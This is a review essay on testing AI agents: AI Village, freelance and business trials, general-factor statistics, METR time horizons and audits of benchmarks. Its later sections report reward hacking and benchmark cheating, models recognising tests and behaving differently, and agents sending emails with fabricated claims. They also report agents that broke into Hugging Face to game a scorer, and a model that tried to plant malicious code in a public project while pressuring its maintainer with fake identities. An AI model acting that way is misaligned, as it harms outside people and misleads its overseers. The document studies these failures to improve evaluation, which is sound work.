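AI Village, which a charity has run since April 2025, gives a group of agents a new goal every week or so. Each agent has its own computer, email account and internet access, and they share a group chat. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that after about 40 actions, an agent writes down what it wants to remember and then starts afresh with only its notes. It keeps these notes from one goal to the next, for months.

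Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reviews 16 goals and 19 models. The agents raised about $2,000 for charity, brought 23 people to an event in a San Francisco park and sold about $200 worth of merchandise. They also recruited 39 people for an experiment but mistakenly left out a control group. Claude Opus 4.5's blog gained 98 subscribers in a week.

People helped much more with some of these results than with others. At first, anyone watching could write in the group chat, and viewers gave advice, got agents unstuck and occasionally misled them. The charity money and the park event both date from this period. The organisers closed the chat to viewers partway through the merchandise contest, according to Tekofsky, though Binksmith dates the change to August 2025. After that, the organisers typically sent one message to set the week's goal and up to four more to steer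 the agents. Viewers still made up much of the audience and some of the customers. Agents also need approval before contacting people, because they sent emails with made-up claims about partnerships.

In 2026, newer models attempted the charity goal again and raised only $510. AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) attributes this mainly to a lack of human interest, since viewers could no longer take part and AI-run fundraisers were no longer new. The agents also did most of their promotion on sites for other agents, and those agents had no money to donate. They made better websites and a promotional video, so the amount raised is a poor measure of how their abilities changed.

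The agents also affect each other. OpenAI's o3 once claimed to have a list of 93 contacts that did not exist, and the other agents spent more than eight hours on it. When the organisers gave some goals to a single agent, it usually did about as well as the whole group. An agent's low score in the Village may therefore be due to the other agents, or to what it happened to note earlier. After Gemini 2.5 Pro had noted several errors on a website, it expected more and blamed the site for its own misplaced clicks. The Village had only one copy of each model, so nobody can tell whether another copy would have done the same.

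### Freelance projects

Paid projects are a more controlled test than an open goal because every agent gets the same assignment. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the existing test closest to Ng's proposal to use a job as a test of general intelligence. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video animation and game development. The agent receives the client's instructions and files. Human evaluators then compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

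The best agent at launch, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects, or six of the 240. This was far below the scores of similar agents on replicas of office software, probably because a whole project takes much longer and has to meet a professional standard. Agents have improved so much since October 2025 that this result is weak evidence of how well current ones would perform.

The grading method is closer to real work than a check of a database, since a client cares about the finished product. But it depends on human judgement, and the test leaves out much of a freelancer's job, such as finding clients and asking them what they want. A failed project in the test also doesn't damage anyone's business, whereas one in real employment could.

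### What a single case can support

Real businesses confront agents with events that no designer would have thought of, such as the onion contract. They also test whether people will pay for what an agent makes, which the designers of a simulation can only assume. Claude's shop is only one case, but it is enough to show that an agent can run a small business with few losing weeks if people do the physical work, and that a customer can talk the agent into an illegal deal.

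A single case cannot show how often something happens or which model is better. Andon Labs replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5 at the Stockholm café, and the results seemed to improve. But Gemini had run the café during its opening, when newspaper coverage brought in unusual customers, and GPT-5.5 took over a business that was already set up. A fair comparison would need many similar cafés, with a model randomly assigned to manage each one.

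When Andon Labs asked GPT-5.5 to justify the café's opening hours, it replied that they were ideal because there were no sales at other times, but the café had never been open then. Similarly, a shop that has never faced a dishonest customer provides no evidence about how its agent would handle one.

Andon Labs has partly solved this problem by copying a real business at a chosen moment, along with the agent's whole history, and continuing in simulation. It tried this after Gemini, which was running a real radio station, agreed to play a song associated with Nazi marches. The team repeated the request 25 times with each of several models. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. Even 25 refusals leave some doubt, since a model that plays the song 11% of the time would refuse all 25 requests in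 about one in 20 such tests.

Petersson reports that agents in these copies show far fewer signs of suspecting a simulation, especially in the first few exchanges. After that, the customers are simulated again, and the history becomes less real with every message. The method is therefore better for testing a single decision, such as whether to play a song, than for simulating another year of running a shop.

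## Statistical studies: does success in one environment predict success in another?

A single shop or café cannot show whether agents that do well in one environment also tend to do well in others, so researchers compare many agents on several tests, as in this invented example.

| Agent | Released | Maze game | Web shopping | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 20 | 15 | 30 |
| B | 2024 | 40 | 35 | 45 |
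| C | 2025 | 60 | 50 | 70 |
| D | 2026 | 80 | 75 | 90 |

All three scores rise from A to D, as one would expect if a single ability drove them. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together, from −1 (one falls steadily as the other rises) to 1 (both rise steadily). The correlation between the maze game and web shopping scores is 0.995. It would be 0 if agent D had scored 10 at web shopping instead of 75, so one agent can change the result completely in such a small sample.

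In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain it. A common way to estimate such a factor is to find the weighted average of the test scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between test-takers. If *K* tests all have a correlation of *r* with one another, this average accounts for

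(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

of the differences. With five tests, that is 20% if the scores are unrelated and 84% if every correlation is 0.8. In people, the share is typically 40% to 60%, according to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. A large share shows that scores rise together but not why. One mechanism could cause it, and so could many overlapping ones.

### Newer models are better at nearly everything

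The invented agents also differ in age, which could explain the whole pattern. Among children aged 3 to 12, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Similarly, newer language models have usually had more training than older ones, so a sample that covers several years will show positive correlations between almost any two tests.

Krakauer measured the effect of release date using 19 models with scores on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. A single factor accounted for 90% of the differences in the models' scores. Release date alone accounted for between 47% and 72% of the differences, depending on the test. After he subtracted the score predicted from each model's release date, a single factor accounted for 77% of the remaining differences.

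The general factor therefore does not come only from progress over time. But models released in the same month can differ greatly in size and amount of training, and Krakauer did not adjust for that. He treats many of his results as provisional because he had so few models. For example, on four of the tests, the factor's share fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released after September 2024, when companies began to sell models specialised in reasoning. The later group contained only four models.

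### The general factor in AI scores

Larger samples also point to a strong general factor, although an early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), separated the capabilities of 29 models into comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports correlations of 0.43 and 0.51 between comprehension and the other two. Comprehension also correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size.

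In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac analyzed the scores of 591 models on 12 benchmarks. They found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the differences in scores. Larger models scored higher on this factor, with diminishing returns. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call it "achievement" rather than intelligence because it resembled accumulated knowledge more than the ability to solve new problems.

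Those studies mostly used question-and-answer tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) included two tests in which an agent has to act: τ²-bench, which tests customer service, and Terminal-Bench, where agents work by typing commands into a computer. Across 156 models and ten benchmarks, one factor accounted for 75% of the differences in scores.

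The correlation between test scores and the factor was 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, 0.83 for Terminal-Bench and 0.82 for τ²-bench, a customer service test. Squaring these figures gives the share of the differences between models' scores that the factor explains, which is about 89% for GPQA Diamond but 67% for τ²-bench. If the factor were all that Terminal-Bench and τ²-bench had in common, the correlation between them would be about 0.68 (0.834 × 0.818), and scores on one would explain a little under half of the differences on the other. That is useful for guessing which of two models is better, but not for deciding whether to let a model handle refunds.

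Haznitrama and colleagues also found an ability that the general factor doesn't seem to measure. They gave ten models picture puzzles in which the solver infers a pattern from a grid of shapes. Scores on these puzzles had almost no correlation (0.09) with average scores on 11 standard benchmarks, but a correlation of 0.87 with scores on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Only six models had ARC-AGI-2 scores, so the 0.87 correlation could easily change with more data.

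### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If scores mostly rise together, one number per model can summarise them. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this for about 40 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the statistical framework behind it, which resembles item response theory, a method for designing exams. In its usual form, this method estimates a capability *C* for each model, and a difficulty *D* and a slope *a* for each test, so that the expected score is

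1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

*Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. For a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, the formula predicts scores of 27% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 73% for GPT-5. Because all the benchmarks share one scale, the index can compare models that never took the same test, such as an old model and a new one.

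The overall ranking does not seem to depend much on which benchmarks go into it. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compared the index with another built from different benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions. Some of this agreement must arise because both indices rise over time. The index also takes each model's best score on each benchmark in any setting, which favours models tested in many ways.

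Such an index cannot show that a single ability exists, because its formula assumes one. A model that was very good at mathematics and very bad at games would get a middling score.

### What a test's name can hide

A method that allows for several abilities can show which of them a test depends on. *BenchMIRT*, released by the Allen Institute for AI in September 2026, extends item response theory in this way. It used the answers of 100 models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without information about what each benchmark was supposed to measure. The analysis produced two main dimensions, which the researchers identified as general reasoning and safety.

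Some tests turned out not to measure what their purpose suggests. Scores on BBQ, a test of social bias usually counted as a safety benchmark, had a correlation of 0.85 with general reasoning and −0.06 with safety. In one BBQ question, a grandfather and grandson are trying to book an Uber, and the model must not rely on stereotypes about age. An unbiased model can still do badly because it loses track of who is who.

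The method also predicted whether a model would answer an unseen question correctly 79% of the time, compared with 70% for a guess based on the model's average score on that benchmark. But all the models date from March 2025 or earlier, and the 16 benchmarks were six reasoning tests and ten safety tests, with no games or other environments. It is therefore not surprising that the two dimensions were reasoning and safety, and Ai2 acknowledges that a different mix of tests could produce different dimensions. The same analysis of games might show, for instance, whether a maze mainly tests planning or the ability to read a screen.

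### Games and other benchmarks

Hu and colleagues compared how eight models ranked on the games in lmgame-Bench with how they ranked on 20 other benchmarks. Rankings on the box-pushing puzzle *Sokoban* correlated with those on mathematics and programming, *Tetris* and the number puzzle *2048* with pattern puzzles, and the courtroom game *Ace Attorney* with language.

They then tried to predict the rankings in each game from scores in five areas: language, physics, vision, mathematics and programming. The table shows the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings.

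| Game | Correlation |
|---|---|
| *Sokoban* | 0.93 |
| *Candy Crush* | 0.86 |
| *Ace Attorney* | 0.85 |
| *Tetris* | 0.83 |
| *Super Mario Bros* | 0.30 |
| *2048* | 0.25 |

The high figures are much weaker evidence than they look, because the formula has five weights and a constant to adjust and only eight models to fit. An ordinary formula with that many weights would typically reach a correlation of about 0.8 even with random numbers. The published weights are all zero or positive, and requiring this would reduce such chance fits, but a convincing test would use the formula to predict the rankings of models that were not used to set the weights.

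The low correlations don't prove that *Super Mario Bros* and *2048* test separate abilities either. In *Super Mario Bros*, one model's distance score could vary by hundreds of points between runs. In *2048*, all eight models scored between 106 and 129 with the full harness, while random play scored 100. Scores that are mostly luck, or nearly the same for every model, are unlikely to correlate strongly with other scores. *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (2025) reports similar links between games and benchmarks, but it comes from the same project, so it is not an independent check.

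### Training on one game and testing elsewhere

If researchers train a model on one game and it improves at another task, the training caused the improvement. A correlation between scores can't show this, because the model's size or release date might explain both. Hu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by trial and error on a simple version of either *Sokoban* or *Tetris*, then tested it on other tasks, including Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about rearranging blocks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop.

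| Test | Before | After *Sokoban* | After *Tetris* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sokoban*, 6 × 6 board | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
| *Tetris*, one type of block | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Blocksworld, in text | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| Blocksworld, two-dimensional | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| WebShop | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| BIRD (database queries) | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |

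Training on *Sokoban* roughly doubled the model's score in *Tetris* and more than tripled it in two-dimensional Blocksworld. But it made no real difference to Blocksworld in text, which suggests the model learned more about handling grids than about planning. Its improvement in WebShop is harder to explain this way because WebShop doesn't use a grid. The model may have become better at working over several turns, or just more used to the researchers' prompt format, which was the same in training and testing.

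The model's mathematics score did not improve, although at 89.5% it had little room to. The model got worse at database queries, much as SIMA 2 got worse at other tasks after training on games. The experiment used one small model and two very simple games, so it cannot rule out that other games would help with mathematics. It does show that correlation does not guarantee transfer, since *Sokoban* rankings correlated with mathematics and programming rankings, but training on *Sokoban* improved neither skill.

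Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other. *Cross-Entropy Games for Language Models* (2025) describes text games whose scores depend on the probability a language model assigns to a piece of text. Practice at "Single Text" helped with "Dex Texts" more than practice at "Dex Texts" helped with "Single Text". A correlation cannot show this difference, because it is the same in both directions.

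### The time horizon

Correlations also don't measure how good an agent is in absolute terms. Halving every web shopping score in the invented table would leave all the correlations unchanged. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compares levels of ability on a common scale of human working time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert takes to complete tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work unattended.

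METR has experts and agents attempt the same tasks, then fits a curve to the agents' results. For an agent with horizon *h*, the chance of completing a task that takes an expert time *t* is

1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

where β measures how much harder longer tasks are. With METR's average β of 0.6, an agent with a two-hour horizon has a 65% chance on a one-hour task and a 35% chance on a four-hour task. To have an 80% chance, it needs tasks of about 24 minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, also found that 80% horizons were about five times shorter than 50% horizons.

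Most of METR's tasks involved software, so its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to nine existing benchmarks. The leading models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, mathematics contests and science questions. Their horizons for computer use, on OSWorld and WebArena, were 40 to 100 times shorter. Yet horizons grew at a similar rate in both groups, with computer use about two years behind. Two abilities can therefore improve together while agents remain far better at one than the other.

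The size of the gap is uncertain because METR had only overall scores for the computer-use tests and had to assume the value of β. Inaccurate clicking may also explain much of the early weakness on OSWorld. But the gap does not seem to have closed. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 41.7% of the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*, which take people a median of 1.6 hours. If every task is treated as having the median length, METR's formula gives a horizon of very roughly one hour. By comparison, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models now have a horizon of about a working week on METR's own tasks.

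The time-horizon scale is also uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. In some areas, length barely matters. For example, METR found little connection between the length of a video and how well models answered questions about it.

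### From scores to paid work

Among people, the general factor strongly predicts job performance. Psychologists know this because they compared test scores with how people did at work. Finding a general factor in AI scores with the same mathematics does not show that it predicts how well AI systems perform outside the tests. Chollet's demand that benchmark makers measure how well their tests predict success at real tasks applies here too.

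METR's tasks are closer to real work than any game, but they still omit much of it. METR reports that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graded on the overall quality of their work instead of by automatic checks alone. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

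There is even less evidence for games and simulated worlds. Some of the problems in Claude's real shop had already appeared in Vending-Bench, but that comparison covered only a few cases and did not measure a correlation across many agents. Performance in *Sokoban* has been tentatively linked to performance on other benchmarks and in a simulated shop. None of the studies described here compared scores in *Pokémon*, *Minecraft*, *ARC-AGI-3* or a social game with performance at paid work.

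A study of whether game scores predict performance on real work would need several dozen models tested in the same harness, with scores on both the games and real assignments such as those in the Remote Labor Index. It would also have to show that game scores improve on predictions made from each model's release date and general benchmark scores. Otherwise, an employer could simply choose the newest model without testing it on games.

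## Audits of the tests: faulty grading, shortcuts and breaches

Comparisons between benchmarks mean little if the scores are wrong. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) checked how well popular agent benchmarks measure success. They found that an agent that sent only empty replies would have scored 38% on the airline tasks of τ-bench, the customer-service test, slightly more than an agent based on GPT-4o.

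τ-bench includes requests that an agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent passes these tasks if the database stays the same, so it can pass without looking up the ticket or reading the rules. Such requests make up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. They belong in the test, because real customers make them too. But reporting them separately would have exposed the idle agent, which passes all the impossible airline tasks and none of the others.

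### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues surveyed 17 benchmarks that leading AI companies use or that have won awards at academic conferences. They used what they learned to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, then applied it to ten of the 17. The checklist covers two main conditions. An agent should be able to complete a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test, and the grader should pass the agent if and only if it has completed the task. Seven of the ten benchmarks violated the condition on tasks, seven violated the one on grading, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results.

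Some tasks were impossible to pass. In OSWorld, 13 of the 46 tasks for the Chrome browser had broken because the live websites they relied on had changed. Zhu and colleagues estimated that this lowered one leading agent's score by 28 percentage points. That is the most any agent could lose, because it equals the share of broken tasks. An agent that would have failed some of those tasks anyway would lose less.

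Other graders accepted wrong work. In KernelBench, agents write fast code for graphics processors, and the benchmark tests it on random data. The tests varied the numbers but never the shape of the data or its layout in memory, so they passed code that would fail on other inputs. This inflated agents' scores by about 31 percentage points. Even small grading errors can change a ranking. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix bugs in real software, incorrect fixes passed on 5.2% of the tasks, yet 24% of the top 50 places on the leaderboard were wrong, presumably because the leading scores were close together.

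An agent can also earn the score without attempting the work. SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, stored its tests where the agent could access them, so an agent could score 100% without doing any of the jobs.

### How easily agents can cheat

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended work. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built an automated auditor, BenchJack, which inspects a benchmark and tries to build a working cheat. They ran it on ten benchmarks, including WebArena and OSWorld. It reached near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks, and it listed 219 separate flaws. The most damaging flaws came from basic design choices, such as running the agent and the grader in the same environment, or trusting results that the agent could alter.

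Wang and colleagues then had a second agent repair each benchmark before BenchJack tried again. The repairs stopped almost all of the original cheats, but BenchJack soon found new ones on most benchmarks. After three rounds of repairs, it could cheat on fewer than 10% of the tasks in four benchmarks with sounder designs, and on none in two of them, WebArena and OSWorld. A more capable auditor might still find ways to cheat on these.

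A later audit produced a much lower figure. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports that three leading models looked for shortcuts in 1,860 command-line tasks and passed 409 of them (22%) without doing the work. These models had no access to the grading code, whereas BenchJack did, which probably explains much of the difference.

The agents in both audits had instructions to cheat, so the audits measure how easy cheating is, not how often it happens. But cheating also occurs in published results, and Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a programming model with a reported score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. It had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the history of the software it was supposed to fix. Without those answers, its score would have been about 61%.

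### Models that recognise a test

Whether an agent knows it is being tested matters little if the test measures skill, since an agent can't solve a maze just by recognising it as a test. It matters much more if the test is meant to show how the agent will behave after release.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, studied this with simulated cybersecurity challenges. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 100 scenarios, each with a target the model was allowed to attack. They counted how often a model tried to get malicious code to someone outside the exercise, such as a volunteer who maintains public software. They also read each model's private reasoning for signs that it had noticed the simulation.

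| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Stated that its tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

Recognizing the test can distort these results in either direction. A model that thinks the outside world is fake may attack because it expects to hurt nobody, and so look more dangerous than it is. GPT-6 Astra's 32% could be too high for this reason. A model that thinks the examiners are checking its conduct may hold back, which would make it look safer than it is.

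Mythos 5 suggested in only 2% of its runs that its conduct might be under test. Newer Claude models suggested this much more often and attacked much less, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether these models have better values or are just better at recognizing the test. Cannell's condition that agents in a simulated world must not know they are being tested is becoming harder to meet.

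Asking a model what it would do is not a good substitute for observing what it does. Järviniemi and colleagues took the record of a real run in which Mythos 5 had attacked a software project, and added evidence to the model's notes that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With enough of this evidence, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task without being asked, it attacked in every run, even with 16 such additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. The refund experiment found a similar gap between judging an action and carrying it out, although its agents lacked evidence rather than failing to act on it.

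Sealed tests are therefore better at revealing problems than at showing that a model is safe. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend taking bad behaviour seriously even when a model suspects a simulation, partly because some models also suspect one in ordinary use. Good behaviour from a model that has recognised the test is much weaker evidence of what it will do after release. These findings come only from cybersecurity tasks and rely on models' written reasoning, which may not reflect everything that influences them.

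### Two tests that reached outside systems

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. METR investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate environments were involved between 7 and 13 July. The agents found a cheat that worked across the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it.

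According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR counted more than 70,000 messages on a message board that the agents had no permission to use, and 700 agents that joined the attack. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so the break-in grew out of an attempt to earn an undeserved score, a fault the audits had also found in many benchmarks. The message board also spoiled the test as a measurement, because the results of 1,200 agents that exchange methods are not independent.

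The other incident happened during AISI's own testing later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs by seven models on simulated computer networks. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total on the real internet. Nine of the ten runs were among Mythos 5's 43, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms, and the tenth was by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

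No agent had escaped from a sealed environment. AISI had deliberately provided internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, as was common in such tests. Some instructions were faulty, and agents wrongly concluded that the challenge had no permitted solution. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards forbidden methods. If so, an unsolvable task can endanger outsiders as well as lower a score. Faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

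A test in a connected environment is also a deployment. The maintainer had not agreed to take part in an experiment and was dealing with a model that had fewer safeguards than the public versions. Connected tests therefore belong late in any sequence of stages and need at least the precautions of a public release. The evidence for allowing them has to come from sealed tests, but some of the best models recognise these as tests. AISI (2026) concluded that environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

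Examiners also have to check that test environments are isolated as intended. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but someone had connected it to the internet by mistake.

### Remedies and what they cost in realism

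Several repairs can be made without making the tests less realistic. Zhu and colleagues recommend running an automatic solver to prove that every task is possible, clearing old data between tasks, and checking that the agent has not changed anything it should have left alone. Applying their checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, removed an overestimate of 33 percentage points. Running an agent that does nothing is also easy, and would have revealed the problem in τ-bench before its release.

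**Hidden tasks** stop developers from preparing for a test, as the secret games in *ARC-AGI-3* are meant to do. But hiding tasks doesn't fix a faulty grader, and it keeps outsiders from checking the tasks for mistakes. Hidden tasks are also hard to run on the live internet, because an agent's searches and messages could reveal them, so hidden tests tend to use a sealed copy, which is less realistic.

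**Replayed logs** let researchers return to a real situation and change one detail at a time, as in the experiments on Mythos 5's notes. A replay becomes less realistic with every step the agent takes, as do Andon Labs' copies of real businesses. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of these replays because it suspected a simulation too often. Replays also can't cover a situation that has never occurred.

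**Human review** can leave the environment unchanged, so its main drawback is the labour it requires. For *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, language models read every run and people checked each suspected cheat. The reviewers counted an attempt to cheat only if the agent's commands showed its purpose, because some models reveal much more of their reasoning than others.

A large company cannot review every transcript by hand. After a first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of its four incidents, Anthropic widened the search to 481 million and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. Transcripts can also be faked. According to noze, METR found that 7% of those it examined in the Hugging Face case were spoofed. Reviewing transcripts afterward is also too late to prevent harm during the run. Monitoring during the run can block a harmful action, but it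 also prevents examiners from seeing what the agent would have done next.

**Sealed networks** protect outsiders best but reduce realism the most. AISI had given its agents internet access to match a real attacker's tools (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). After the incident it paused its riskiest tests, and by October it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and redesigned its evaluations. It tested GPT-6 Astra in a world simulated entirely by language models, so none of the attacks could reach a real person (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026).

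A compromise would be to let agents download approved tools but not send or post anything. AISI's agents had internet access mainly for such downloads, so this would keep much of what the test needed. It would not show how agents treat strangers they can contact, which was the problem in July.
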